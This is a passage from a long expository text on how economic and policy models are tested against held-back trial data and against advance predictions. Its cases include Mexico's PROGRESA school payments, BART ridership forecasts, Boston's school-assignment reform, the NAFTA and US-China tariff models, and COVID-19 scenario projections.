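Todd and Wolpin concluded that the model forecast the programme accurately, though better for girls than for boys. The attendance forecasts in the first four rows are very close to the measured figures. The model was less accurate about the payments' effects on attendance, and those effects are what a ministry pays for. It got boys' attendance right in the paid villages partly because two errors offset each other. It underestimated boys' attendance in the unpaid villages in 1998 (68.8%, against an actual 72.5%) and overestimated the effect of the payments. For boys, the model's forecast of that effect was off by 3.9 points, while assuming no effect would have been off by 3.8.

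The measured effects are uncertain, however. The comparison for boys includes only 262 in paid villages and 182 in unpaid ones, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −4 to 12 points, or wider if neighbours behave alike. The predicted effect of 7.7 points is well inside that interval. Todd and Wolpin would have needed about 1,900 boys in each group to reliably distinguish an effect of 7.7 points from one of 3.8. They restricted their sample to landless families partly to keep the computing manageable, and they note that the effects for boys in the full sample were larger and similar to those for girls. In *Education Choices in Mexico* (2010), Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago measured an effect of 6.6 points for boys of the same ages in the families that officials first classed as poor. The model probably did better for boys than its own test suggests, but the test was too small to establish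 this.

### A schedule the trial did not include

Mexican law didn't allow the government to offer different payments to different eligible families, so the trial tested one payment schedule. Todd and Wolpin used their model to simulate others, following each family from marriage until its youngest child reached 16.

| Schedule | Cost per family (pesos) | Girls' average years of schooling | Boys' average years of schooling |
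|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 0 | 6.29 | 6.42 |
| Original schedule | 26,096 | 6.83 | 6.96 |
| Original amounts, grades 6–9 only | 15,691 | 6.67 | 6.79 |
| 1.43 times the amounts, grades 6–9 only | 25,193 | 6.97 | 7.07 |
| Bonus of 30,000 for finishing ninth grade | 36,996 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 5,000 a year with no conditions | 237,000 | 6.41 | 6.53 |

In the model, ending the payments for grades three to five saves 40% of the cost but loses about 30% of the gain in schooling, even though nearly every child attended those grades anyway. Schooling falls because money for a younger child also makes it easier for the family to do without an older child's wages. If the government spends the savings on larger payments for the higher grades, the gain in schooling is about a quarter larger than under the original schedule, for slightly less money.

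A trial of one schedule can't give this kind of answer. But the held-back villages checked the model's prediction only for the original payments, and the new schedule depends on how older children respond to larger ones. The model did worst on children who had finished primary school and fallen behind, overstating the effect on them by 9 points for girls and 15 for boys. Those groups were tiny (66 girls and 96 boys in the paid villages), so the error may be largely due to chance, but they include many of the children the new schedule is meant to keep in school. The new schedule is still better if the model exaggerates every child's response by the same proportion, but its advantage could disappear if the model exaggerates only the older children's response.

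The simulations also hold children's wages fixed. If many children leave work for school, employers may have to pay the rest more, which could draw some back to work. When Todd and Wolpin simulated a 25% rise in child wages, the gain in schooling shrank to 85% of its original size for girls and 69% for boys. Attanasio and colleagues later estimated that the programme had raised child wages by about 6%, so the gain probably shrank much less. They also reported that Mexico had begun to pilot two schedules without primary-school payments.

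### Using both arms instead

Attanasio and colleagues used all of the same Mexican data to estimate their model, holding none back. They thought the random variation in payments was more useful for building a better model than for checking one. Using both the treatment and control groups let them drop the assumption that a peso of school payment affects a family exactly as much as a peso of lost wages.

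There are good reasons to doubt that assumption. Parents may value extra money differently when a child is out at work. The payments also went to mothers, whereas a child's wages may go to the child or the father. Attanasio and colleagues estimated their model for boys aged 10 to 16 and found that a peso of payment weighed about four times as much in the decision as a peso of wages. They firmly rejected equal weights. The effect on attendance isn't four times as large, because the model isn't linear.

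They then estimated a version on the control villages alone, with equal weights, as Todd and Wolpin had done. It predicted that the payments would raise boys' enrolment by 3.1 percentage points, against a measured 5.0. The model estimated on both arms gave 4.7. They took this as evidence that their model predicts the programme better than Todd and Wolpin's, but the comparison is uneven because their model was fitted partly to data from the paid villages, while the 3.1 was predicted without those data. The 3.1 is also within the measured effect's margin of error, about 3.5 points either way. The estimated weights themselves are stronger evidence against equal weights.

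Equal weights should make a model understate the effect of payments, as in the 3.1, yet Todd and Wolpin's model also used them and overstated the effect on boys. Other differences between the models must matter too. In Todd and Wolpin's model, couples choose for all their children together, while Attanasio and colleagues' model treats each child separately. Still, Attanasio and colleagues also found that moving the primary-school money to older children would greatly increase the programme's effect, nearly doubling it in their simulations. This agreement is some reassurance about the new schedule, though both models use data from the same villages.

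A later study of PROGRESA in Mexican cities also suggests that it matters who receives the money. Angelucci and Attanasio used spending records from families outside the programme, and from recipients before it began, to estimate how the share spent on food changes as families get richer. The share usually falls, so they predicted it would fall for families receiving payments, but it rose. This wasn't a randomised trial, but among households headed by single women, where there was no husband to bargain with, the spending pattern stayed stable after the payments began. Angelucci and Attanasio suspect that giving the money to wives changed who decided what to buy.

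### Paying teachers to turn up

Duflo, Hanna and Ryan held back the control group's data to test their model. From 2003, a charity in rural India gave teachers in 60 randomly chosen schools cameras with tamper-proof clocks, and a pupil photographed the teacher with the class at the start and end of each day. These teachers got a fixed monthly salary for 20 days' attendance, with 5% more for each extra day and 5% less for each day they fell short, to a maximum of ten days. The control group, teachers in 60 other schools, got the fixed salary and were reminded that they could lose their jobs for too many absences.

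The treatment combined money with surveillance, so it matters which group of schools was used to estimate the model. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan estimated a model of teachers' daily decisions using data from the schools with cameras, assuming that only the money mattered. They then removed the money from the model and predicted attendance in the other schools. If the cameras had also made teachers turn up, the model would have overpredicted attendance in the schools without them. According to Todd and Wolpin, the predictions were accurate, and Duflo, Hanna and Ryan concluded that the cameras had added little to the effect of the money.

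That inference is reasonable but not certain, because a model that overstated the effect of the money could have hidden a real effect of the cameras. They also used the control schools to choose between versions of the model, two of which did about equally well. A version chosen because it best fits one set of data tends to fit new data less well. They also calculated that a different pay scheme could have achieved the same attendance for 22% less. Like the prediction for the Mexican schedule, this went beyond what the trial tested.

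### Mixed results elsewhere

Similar tests of other models have had mixed results. In Boston, a trial gave one group of poor families housing vouchers for use only in neighbourhoods with little poverty, and another group vouchers for use anywhere. Galiani, Murphy and Pantano built a model of where families choose to live without using data on the families with unrestricted vouchers, and it reproduced those families' moves well. In Canada, Lise, Seitz and Smith used data from a control group to model job search by long-term welfare recipients, then predicted the effect of topping up the wages of those who found full-time jobs. The predictions were very good for British Columbia, but in New Brunswick fewer people moved into work than the model predicted.

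Choi had less success predicting the effects of welfare reforms in Minnesota and Vermont. Under the old rules, recipients lost a dollar of benefit for every dollar they earned. The trials cut this to 62 cents in Minnesota and 75 cents in Vermont. Choi estimated six versions of a model on Minnesota's control group, and some matched that group's work and welfare patterns very well. But Minnesota recipients under the new rules worked substantially fewer hours, while the models predicted a small fall or even a rise. In Vermont, the model predicted an increase in the number of people on welfare, but the reform didn't change it. A model can therefore closely fit the people it was estimated on and still get the direction of a policy's effect wrong.

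A holdout sample can be non-random. Keane and Wolpin estimated a model of work, marriage and welfare on data from several American states and held back Texas, where benefits were much lower. They judged the model's forecasts for Texas more plausible than those of a purely statistical model. A test like this checks predictions well outside the range of the data used to estimate the model. But if the predictions fail, the cause may be some other difference between Texans and people in the other states, a possibility that random assignment would have ruled out.

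### Why holding data back can be worth the loss

Attanasio and colleagues had a point that a modeller who holds back half of a trial has half as much data to learn from. In standard Bayesian statistics, someone choosing between fixed models should use every observation both to estimate the models and to compare them. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, accept this. (Wolpin also worked on the Mexican model.) They argue for holding data back because models are rarely fixed. Modellers try one version, look at the fit, change something and try again, and usually report only the final version. Ordinary measures of fit penalise a model for being complicated, but not for the number of versions tried before it.

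In their set-up, a government has tested one level of school subsidy and wants to know what double that level would do. It hires two economists with rival models and rewards each according to how well their model fits the data. Like Todd and Wolpin's model, each assumes that families respond to the subsidy as they respond to something else about their finances, such as the child's wage. An economist who has all the data can improve the fit by quietly dropping this assumption and estimating the subsidy's effect separately. But the model's estimate is then the difference between the treatment and control groups, which the government could have calculated itself.

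Now suppose the government releases only the control group's results and rewards each economist according to the probability their model gave to the effect the trial measured. With the right formula for the reward, economists do best on average by reporting what they believe. They can't adjust their models to a result they haven't seen. Once the government has chosen between the models, it releases the rest of the data and both economists re-estimate, so holding back the data harms only the choice of model.

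Schorfheide and Wolpin worked through an invented example with 1,000 people, half of them subsidised. The government's predictions were best when it withheld 500 results, an entire arm, and much worse when the economists saw everything. Withholding fewer left too little evidence to separate the models, and withholding more left the economists with poor estimates. Even with a whole arm held back, the government chose correctly only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, where the correct choice was the model that a full and honest analysis would have favoured. The numbers depend on the set-up, and real models are far more complicated. But the example suggests that one held-back arm gives modest evidence for choosing between two models, and is more useful for keeping modellers honest.

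### From Mexico to Morocco

All these tests concern people much like those the modellers had studied. A ministry in another country has a harder problem, since it may have no trial of its own. Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, imagined a Moroccan planner who is considering school payments and has only the Mexican trial's results and ordinary Moroccan data from before any programme. They used four methods to choose which children to offer payments, then checked these choices against an actual randomised trial in Morocco.

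The simplest method assumed that Moroccan children would respond as Mexican children of the same age and sex had. A machine-learning method searched the Mexican data for finer groups of children whose responses differed. The other two methods were structural models. One was a flexible version of Todd and Wolpin's matching idea, and the other was based on the model of Attanasio and colleagues, in which families take the future into account.

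Gechter and colleagues scored each method by the decisions it led to, adding up the gains in enrolment and subtracting the cost, rather than by how close its predicted effects were. If one method predicts an effect of 6 points and another predicts 12, and the planner would pay for any effect above 4, both lead to the same decision and get the same score.

The simple method and the forward-looking structural model did best, though they recommended payments for rather different children. The machine-learning method seems to have found differences specific to Mexico. The flexible structural model had few assumptions to constrain it and seems to have fitted noise. Gechter and colleagues call these results preliminary because they cover one pair of countries, while the group had prepared data from seven settings. If the result holds up, a structural model that takes great effort to build was about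 as useful to the planner as a table of Mexican effects by age and sex. However, only the structural model could be used to evaluate a new payment schedule.

### How close is close enough

Todd and Wolpin offer no threshold for passing a holdout test, and a general one would make little sense. The Moroccan scoring suggests it is better to ask whether the error would have changed a decision. For Mexican boys in landless families, the model predicted an effect of 7.7 points and the trial measured 3.8. A ministry that needed an effect of at least 3 points to justify the spending would have been right to trust the model, but one that needed 5 would, on the measured figure, have wasted its money. The trial's precision also matters. A measurement that is uncertain by 8 points can't show that a model is accurate to within 2, and many bad models will pass a test against a small trial.

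Judging a model by the levels it predicts is risky. Most of those boys would have gone to school without the payments, so any model that got this right would have come close on attendance, as this one did (77.1% against 76.3%). Modellers should report the predicted effect next to the measured one, with its margin of error, along with what a benchmark rule such as "no effect" would have predicted.

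### Who checks that nobody looked

The method depends on the model builders not knowing the held-back results, but they usually have the data themselves. Schorfheide and Wolpin knew of no policymaker who had used a holdout sample to choose between models. In the cases they knew of, researchers had both arms of the experiment and decided themselves which to ignore. The argument for holding data back then applies only if the researchers behaved as though they had never seen the arm they set aside.

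Hiding the raw data may not be enough either, because the main result may already be public. Todd had co-written a study of PROGRESA's effect on enrolment before the Mexican model appeared, so at least one of the model's builders knew roughly what it should predict. Nothing suggests that she and Wolpin adjusted the model to match, and its errors for boys are mild evidence that they didn't. But readers have to take this on trust, and researchers could be influenced without noticing, for example if they stop revising a model once its forecast looks sensible.

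The organisers of the laboratory choice prediction contests avoided this by collecting every model before they released the results. A government could do the same with a trial by publishing the control group's data, inviting predictions, and releasing the treatment group's data only after a closing date. This would delay the main result by some months and would work only once per trial, because the result can't be hidden again once released. Schorfheide and Wolpin want holdout samples to become standard practice for trials, hoping that researchers would then keep the two sets of data apart. A closing date would let outsiders confirm that researchers had done so.

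## Policy changes as tests of advance predictions

A government that builds a railway or redraws its school zones usually does it for everyone at once, so there is no control group. An economist can still turn the change into a test by publishing a prediction before it happens, so that the results can't have influenced the prediction. The hard part is then separating the effects of the change from the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime.

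### A railway nobody had ridden

In the early 1970s, the cities around San Francisco Bay were getting a new rail network, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). The economist Daniel McFadden and his colleagues recorded how a sample of people travelled before they could use BART, and used the records to predict how many would take the train.

Their model, the multinomial logit, gives each way of travelling a value v for each commuter. The value is a weighted sum of things like cost and travel time, with weights that the researchers estimate from choices they have observed. Tastes that they can't observe add a random amount to each value. If these random amounts follow a certain distribution, the probability that the commuter chooses option j is

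P(j) = exp(v_j) ÷ the sum of exp(v) over all the options

Suppose driving is worth 2 to a commuter and the bus is worth 1. The model gives a 73% chance of driving and a 27% chance of taking the bus. Then a train line opens, and its fare and travel time give it a value of 0.5. The chances become 63% for the car, 23% for the bus and 14% for the train. The researchers can calculate this before anyone has ridden the train if they assume that people weigh a dollar or a minute on a train as they do on a bus.

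The example also shows a weakness of the model. The train takes 14% of the drivers and 14% of the bus riders, because in a logit model a new option never changes the ratio between the old options' shares. A real train would probably attract a larger share of the bus riders than of the drivers. The mixed logit, a later version, removes this restriction by letting the weights vary from person to person.

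The official 1973 forecast was that BART would carry 15% of commuting trips. McFadden's group forecast 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%. McFadden later admitted that "we were lucky to be so accurate", given the size of the standard errors (quoted in Pathak and Shi, 2017, *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*). He still thought the study was strong evidence that models of individual choices could beat conventional methods. This seems right, because even a forecast of 4% or 9% would have been much closer than the official one.

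### New school lists in Boston

Parag Pathak and Peng Shi, who study school assignment, ran a similar test in Boston. Families there rank the public schools they want, and a computer assigns the places. Until 2013 the city had three zones, and a family could rank any school in its own zone, any school within a mile of home, and a few city-wide schools. Officials wanted children to attend schools closer to home, partly to save money on buses. The mayor and the school superintendent delayed choosing a new plan so that Pathak and Shi could forecast the effects of several options.

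The city chose a plan that gives each address its own list of schools. The list includes every school within a mile and the nearest few schools in each of the better quality tiers, which the city bases on test scores. For the average applicant to K1, the younger of the two kindergarten grades, the plan kept about nine of the old options, removed sixteen and added two or three.

The old rankings were unusually good evidence of what families wanted, because Boston's procedure gives them no reason to lie. Each child first applies to the top school on the family's list. A school with too many applicants provisionally keeps those with the highest priority, such as children with a sibling there, and uses lottery numbers to break ties. Rejected children apply to their next choice, where they can displace children the school provisionally kept. This continues until there are no new applications.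 Putting a popular school first therefore doesn't reduce a family's chance of getting its second choice.

In January 2014, before data on the families' new choices were available, Pathak and Shi posted their predictions in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (2014). They predicted three outcomes for each of 14 neighbourhoods and for both kindergarten grades, K1 and K2:

- access to quality, meaning the chance that an average child would get a place in one of the top two tiers if the family ranked all such schools first
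- travel, meaning the average walking distance from home to the assigned school
- the number of children left without a place after the first round.

To forecast these, they first predicted who would apply from the previous four years of applications, extending a trend only if it was statistically significant. They then simulated each applicant's ranking with a choice model, drew lottery numbers and ran the city's assignment procedure. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results.

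They used a logit model like McFadden's, a mixed logit, and a simple rule with no parameters to estimate. Under the rule, families rank the child's current school first, then a school that a sibling attends, then schools in better tiers, with nearer schools first within each tier. Children still learning English are also assumed to prefer programmes designed for them. School officials had used similar reasoning in their own analysis, so the rule was a fair benchmark.

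Pathak and Shi wrote down in advance their hypothesis that the logit models would do systematically better than the rule. They expected this because, in a trial run that used 2012 data to predict 2013, when the choice lists did not change, the logit models had beaten the rule on nearly every outcome.

### The rule that was right by accident

Pathak and Shi's article *How well do structural demand models work?* (2021) reports that the choice models did not consistently beat the simple rule. Their 2018 manuscript of the article gives the errors in detail. Each figure in the table combines the errors for the 14 neighbourhoods, and smaller is better. For the last two columns, Pathak and Shi repeated the calculation with the children who actually applied in 2014 instead of the ones they had predicted. The mixed logit's errors were almost the same as the ordinary logit's throughout.

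| Outcome | Rule, predicted applicants | Logit, predicted applicants | Rule, true applicants | Logit, true applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 access to quality | 26% | 13% | 22% | 5% |
| K1 distance (miles) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| K1 children without a place | 30 | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| K2 access to quality | 13% | 15% | 22% | 12% |
| K2 distance (miles) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| K2 children without a place | 34 | 41 | 15 | 14 |

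With predicted applicants, the logit model was clearly more accurate than the rule in K1 but less accurate on two of the three outcomes in K2. With the true applicants, it was more accurate on all three outcomes in both K1 and K2, though only narrowly on the number of children without a place.

When Pathak and Shi supplied the actual applicants, the logit model's error in predicting K2 access fell from 15% to 12%, but the rule's error rose from 13% to 22%. The rule had done well with predicted applicants because its mistake about what families wanted had cancelled much of the mistake about who would apply. The rule's 95% prediction range also contained the true access figure in 12 of the 14 neighbourhoods with predicted applicants, but in none with actual applicants. For the logit model, the count rose from five to 11.

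The rule predicted that more than half of families would rank a top-tier school first, but fewer than 35% did. It predicted individual K1 children's first choices nearly as well as the logit model, getting 59% wrong compared with 54%. But it was far worse than the logit model at predicting how many of a neighbourhood's first choices each school would get. Correcting its prediction would require moving 41% of the choices to different schools, compared with 20% for the logit model and 47% for random guessing.

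Pathak and Shi also re-estimated the logit model from the 2014 choices. If the reform had changed what families wanted, as one might expect from Robert Lucas's argument about policy changes, the new estimates should have predicted 2014 much better than the old ones. They did only about as well, with errors for access to quality of 7% in K1 and 13% in K2. Families' preferences therefore seem to have been stable, even though a new website showed them each school's tier. But when Pathak and Shi also supplied the number of schools each family had listed, the K2 error fell from 13% to 7%. The number of schools listed is part of a family's behaviour, so some of the remaining error came from something the choice model left out.

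The 2017 working paper and the 2021 article report the same main finding, but the article makes more modest claims. The 2017 abstract said the results suggested that the models were "indeed 'structural'", and that such models can effectively predict the effects of new policies if forecasts of the inputs are accurate. The 2021 abstract drops both statements. It calls the models discrete choice models, not structural ones, and says they seem to "capture stable components of the preference distribution". The change seems justified, since one reform and one year of choices are little evidence for a general claim about structural models.

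### Whether the errors would have changed the decision

The city had to choose between plans, so a forecast with the same error for every plan would not have affected the choice. Pathak and Shi compared eight plans, including the old zones, on all three outcomes. Nobody can observe what would have happened under the plans Boston rejected, so they used the logit model with 2014 choices and 2014 applicants as their reference. They then counted how often another forecast ranked two plans in the opposite order from the reference.

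With the preferences estimated before the reform and the true applicants, only 5% of the comparisons reversed. With the predicted applicants, 16% did. The rule reversed nearly a third of them, while coin tosses would reverse half. For K1 places in one neighbourhood, Allston-Brighton, the chosen plan was forecast to give 96% access to good schools, behind only a ten-zone plan and a variant of the chosen plan. In the reference calculation it gave 78%, and only the old zones did worse. Pathak and Shi concluded that Boston might have picked another plan with a better forecast of who would apply.

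These percentages probably make the logit model look better than it should, because the reference is also a logit model. They show how sensitive its advice was to the list of applicants, but not whether the advice was correct.

### When to replace a forecast input with the true one

Pathak and Shi's recalculation for school places uses the same method the transport office used when it put the true fuel price into its equation. This method partly answers the Duhem-Quine problem, because it tests one auxiliary assumption separately from the model. But it can also excuse a failed prediction, since a modeller who may replace any input after seeing the result can keep replacing inputs until the prediction looks good.

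The practice is safest when the policy can't affect the input. For example, one city's bus fare has no noticeable effect on the price of fuel. Pathak and Shi found three main errors in their list of applicants, and some excuse the forecast's inaccuracy more than others.

Fewer children than predicted were in programmes for English learners, because another office had changed the eligibility test. The school staff working with Pathak and Shi did not foresee this change, and it would be unfair to blame a model of school choice for the error. Many more children than predicted continued from K1 to K2. Pathak and Shi had misunderstood how the school system records these children, a mistake they think they could possibly have avoided.

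The third error is harder to classify. After years of growth, Boston had significantly fewer new applicants than predicted. The city may simply have had fewer young children that year. Or families may have turned to charter schools, private schools or neighbouring towns, some of them perhaps because the new plan had removed a school they wanted. In that case the reform caused part of the fall in applications. Using the actual applicants instead of the predicted ones would then hide a failure of the model, which was built on the assumption that these families would apply. Pathak and Shi say that their data can't distinguish between these explanations, and that a reliable count of Boston's children in both years would help.

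Even when replacing the forecast applicants with the actual ones is legitimate, the results should include the errors from before and after the replacement, because they measure different things. The logit model's 12% error for K2 access, calculated with the actual applicants, is evidence about how well the model describes families' choices. The 15% error is what a school board could have expected from the forecast it had, since planners never know next year's applicants in advance.

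### What happened after NAFTA

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico took effect in 1994. Economists had predicted its effects with applied general equilibrium models, which represent whole economies, industry by industry, and calculate the prices at which supply equals demand in every market. In *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models*, Kehoe and Kehoe report that four teams predicted gains equivalent to 2% to 5% of GDP for Mexico, about 0.1% for the United States, and none for Canada.

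Welfare gains are hard to check directly, but the models also predicted changes in trade. *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe, 2003) compared the predictions of three of the most prominent models with what happened. These models drastically underestimated NAFTA's effect on trade within North America and missed much of the difference between industries. Kehoe argued that policymakers need such evaluations before they can have confidence in these kinds of models.

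The models predicted badly, but it's hard to say how much of the error came from flaws in the models. The peso collapsed at the end of 1994, within a year of NAFTA taking effect, which made Mexican goods much cheaper for Americans. The models accounted for the tariff changes but not for the peso's fall, so some of the growth in trade that they missed may have had nothing to do with NAFTA.

Adão, Costinot and Donaldson (2024), in *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test*, make this objection to Kehoe's method in general. Kehoe and his co-authors usually calculate the correlation between the changes that a model predicts for each industry and the changes that occur. Suppose that a model is exactly right about the effect of a policy, and that other influences are unrelated to it. The correlation is then

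1 ÷ √(1 + variance due to other influences ÷ variance due to the policy)

If other influences cause nine times as much variance as the policy, a perfect model of the policy's effects gets a correlation of only 0.32. A low correlation may therefore mean that the model is bad or that the policy was a small part of what happened. Adão and colleagues also simulated economies in which they knew the truth, and found that the correlation could rise as a model's predictions about welfare got worse.

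Their objection means that Kehoe's comparison can't show whether the NAFTA models were wrong about the effects of tariffs or only incomplete as forecasts of trade.

### Isolating the effect of tariffs

Adão and colleagues propose a test that works even when most of the change has other causes. Write Δy for the change in a price that occurred, Δx for the change that the model attributes to tariffs, and Δx* for the change that tariffs really caused. Then

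Δy − Δx = (Δx* − Δx) + the effect of everything else

If the model is right about tariffs, the first term on the right is zero, and only the effect of everything else is left. If that effect is unrelated to tariffs, it should be no larger for products with big tariff increases than for the others, which can be checked.

In an invented example, two of four imported products get a new 10% tariff. The model predicts that foreign sellers will not cut their prices, so buyers will pay the whole tariff.

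| Product | New tariff | Predicted price change | Actual price change | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipes | 10% | +10% | +16% | +6 |
| Washing machines | 10% | +10% | +6% | −4 |
| Shoes | none | 0 | +5% | +5 |
| Toys | none | 0 | −3% | −3 |

The model is wrong about every product, but its leftovers average +1 for both the taxed and the untaxed products, so they don't count against its account of tariffs. A rival model predicts that foreign sellers will absorb the whole tariff, so prices will not change. Its leftovers are therefore the actual price changes, which average +11 for the taxed products and +1 for the untaxed ones, so it has missed something that came with the tariffs.

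The real test has more steps because a tariff on one product also affects others. A tariff on Chinese pipes may raise the price of Korean pipes, or affect wages and, through them, the price of American exports.

1. The economists list the tariff changes and rescale them so that their average is zero.
2. For every outcome, such as the price of one product from one country, they add up all the tariff changes, weighting each by its influence on that outcome according to the model. They adjust the weights for control variables and for the importance of each outcome to national welfare. The sum, z, measures how exposed the outcome is to tariffs.
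3. They multiply each outcome's leftover by its z and take the average over all N outcomes:

   β = (1 ÷ N) × the sum of z × (Δy − Δx)

4. They calculate a standard error that allows for the links between products, and reject the model if β is too far from zero to be due to chance.

The test assumes that, apart from factors economists control for, whatever else was moving prices was unrelated to which products got the tariffs. Economists can't establish this from the data alone. The assumption would fail if a government raised tariffs mainly on goods whose import prices were already falling. The taxed products would then have low leftovers even if the model were perfect, and the test could reject it. The same bias could also hide the error of a model that underestimates how much tariffs raise prices. The simplest version of the test also requires tariff changes to be independent from one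 product line to the next, though economists can allow for groups of products whose tariffs moved together.

The test also can't detect an error that is the same for every outcome, because such an error shifts all the leftovers together and doesn't change β. If the tariffs in the example had also raised wages, and the higher wages had raised the prices of all four products by 3%, the average leftovers of taxed and untaxed products would still be equal, and nobody could tell from them that the model had missed the effect.

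### The verdict on the US-China trade war

In 2018 the Trump administration raised tariffs on many imports, and China and other countries retaliated. Fajgelbaum, Goldberg, Kennedy and Khandelwal built a model of the American economy and estimated in 2020 that the trade war had cost the United States $7.2 billion, or 0.04% of GDP. Adão and colleagues tested this model on 24,193 changes in import prices, export prices and tariff revenues, which determine the model's welfare figure.

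The correlation between predicted and actual changes was only 0.04. By the formula above, even a perfect model would produce this correlation if other influences caused about 620 times as much variance as the tariffs. The test gave a β of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.23. A gap this large would often arise by chance (p = 0.52), so Adão and colleagues could not reject the model's predictions.

That could mean the model is good or the test is weak. To find out, they changed three of the model's parameters one at a time and tested each altered version. For two parameters, which describe how foreign sellers and foreign buyers respond to prices, the test rejected some altered versions. For the third, which describes how Americans switch between foreign suppliers, it rejected none, but this parameter hardly affects the welfare estimate. The test can therefore detect some serious errors.

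The test is much less informative about the predicted 0.04% loss. Under an extra assumption about the form of the model's errors, β estimates the average error in the welfare figure, as a percentage of GDP, across all the tariff changes that might have happened. Adão and colleagues call the estimate of 0.15% small, which it is relative to GDP, but it is nearly four times the predicted loss, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.30% to 0.60%. One altered version of the model that the test did not reject had a welfare figure 0.09% of GDP higher on average, more than twice the predicted loss. The test therefore leaves open whether a trade war of this kind slightly harms or slightly benefits the United States.

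The model also did worse in separate tests of its three kinds of outcome. Its predictions roughly matched the data for export prices but differed from the data for import prices and tariff revenues, and the test rejected the model for some of the outcomes. Errors in prices and in revenues may have partly offset each other in the total. A government therefore has less reason to trust the model on who paid for the tariffs than on their total cost.

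None of this was an advance prediction in Boston's sense. Fajgelbaum and colleagues built their model after the tariffs had risen, and estimated parts of it from the same tariff changes. Adão and colleagues checked whether this reuse could make the model pass the test automatically. In their simulations, it sometimes did when the test relied on almost the same comparisons as the estimation. For the real trade war, they found almost no overlap between the comparisons used in the test and those used in the estimation. But they could not check how many versions of the model Fajgelbaum and colleagues had considered.

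### Scoring scenarios in an epidemic

Replacing a wrong input is simple if someone can run the model again. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub dealt with wrong inputs in another way. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it published 14 rounds of projections of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, with four to nine teams of modellers in each round. The teams calculated what would happen under each of four scenarios, rather than trying to predict what would actually happen. The scenarios usually combined two levels of one condition, such as vaccine uptake, with two levels of another, such as how easily a new variant spreads.

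Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, scored the scenarios and the models separately. They first checked whether the true value of each condition fell between the two levels the scenarios assumed. For example, if one scenario assumed that 70% of people would be vaccinated and another 80%, a true figure of 75% would count as a success. They could check 19 of the 28 conditions in the published rounds, and 14 of those succeeded.

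New variants were the biggest problem for the projections. In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Omicron emerged so suddenly that the hub cancelled a further round before publishing it.

Howerton and colleagues scored the models only on weeks and scenarios that had stayed close to reality. They dropped the 79 of 400 weeks that came after an unanticipated variant had grown to more than half of all infections. For each remaining week, they kept the one or two scenarios whose conditions were closest to what happened. This left 31% of the combinations of week and scenario.

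The scenarios were chosen by their conditions (vaccination and the properties of the variants), not by how well their projected admissions matched the real ones. With four scenarios a week, one will often come close to the truth by chance, so picking that one afterwards would make almost any model look good.

Even under these favourable conditions the models were overconfident. For the typical single model, ranges that should have contained the true number of hospital admissions 95% of the time did so only 42% of the time. A combination of all the models, which left out the highest and lowest values, reached 80%. Some of the misses may have come from the scenarios, since even the closest one did not match reality exactly.

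The method can't be used where nobody measured the condition. Howerton and colleagues could not assess the scenarios about restrictions, such as limits on gatherings, in three rounds. In the later rounds, they also could not assess the scenarios about variants that escape immunity, but they treated those rounds as valid throughout. A scenario that can't be shown to be wrong always stays in the sample, so some of the accuracy or error attributed to the models in those rounds may have come from the scenarios.

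### What to record beforehand

A model can usually produce many predictions, so researchers need to publish more than the model before a policy change. Pathak and Shi published their numerical predictions, the outcomes they would measure and the simple rule that the models had to beat. "Access to good schools", for example, could have meant the share of children who got into one, which depends on how many families wanted to. An economist who chose the definition afterwards could have picked the one that made the model look better. Pathak and Shi also wrote down which model they expected to win, so readers could see that they were only partly right.

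The mixed logit took too long to compute, so Pathak and Shi published only its list of variables before the reform and added its forecasts later. This matters little because its results were almost the same as those of the ordinary logit. If it had done much better, readers could reasonably have asked whether anything had changed in between.

The same record should list each input, its predicted value, the source of its true value, and whether the modeller may substitute the true value later. It should also specify what would void the test. Howerton and colleagues used a threshold of half of all infections to decide when a scenario had failed, and a hub could fix such a threshold at the start of each round. Otherwise a modeller can dismiss a year when the model did badly as exceptional, but keep an equally exceptional year when it did well.

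For a test like that of Adão and colleagues, the record should also include why the government chose those products for tariffs. Once prices have moved, it is hard to tell whether officials were responding to trends already under way.

### When history supplies one case

Boston's 14 neighbourhoods are not 14 independent tests, because they had the same reform, in the same year, with the same shortfall in applicants. If the number of new applicants had matched the forecast, the logit model would probably have beaten the rule in both grades, and the published conclusion would have been much more favourable to the model. Nobody knows how often such a shortfall occurs, because the reform happened once. Pathak and Shi's trial run on 2013 data gave no sign of the shortfall.

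For the same reason, the COVID-19 rounds are less independent than they look. Seven of them failed because of just three unanticipated variants, Alpha, Delta and Omicron. The average of 22 weeks before a scenario failed therefore comes from three events in one pandemic, and is a poor guide to how long scenarios would last in the next one.

Adão and colleagues get thousands of observations from a single trade war by comparing products with each other. This comparison can't measure the effects of anything the products share, such as a change in the exchange rate or in the general level of wages, because the trade war provides only one observation of each. Economists have to take those effects from the model, even though they can determine whether the country gains or loses overall.

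More tests of advance predictions would help most, but they are rare. As far as Pathak and Shi knew, theirs was the first study since BART, about forty years earlier, to publish a choice model's predictions before a reform and then check them. Many other cities let families rank schools, and some will change their rules. Publishing a forecast before one of those changes and checking it afterward would be a better test of whether the Boston result holds elsewhere than any further analysis of the Boston data.

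## Testing simulations of whole systems

Pathak and Shi may get a second test if another city changes its school lists, but there is no second world on which to test a model of the world's population and industry. Modellers of such systems write simulations, which are computer programs that calculate a system's state step by step from rules about its parts, and they have to test the rules without an experiment.

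### Stocks, flows and feedback

System dynamics, the method Forrester founded, describes a system by its stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, and the flows that change them. Feedback occurs when a stock influences its own flows.

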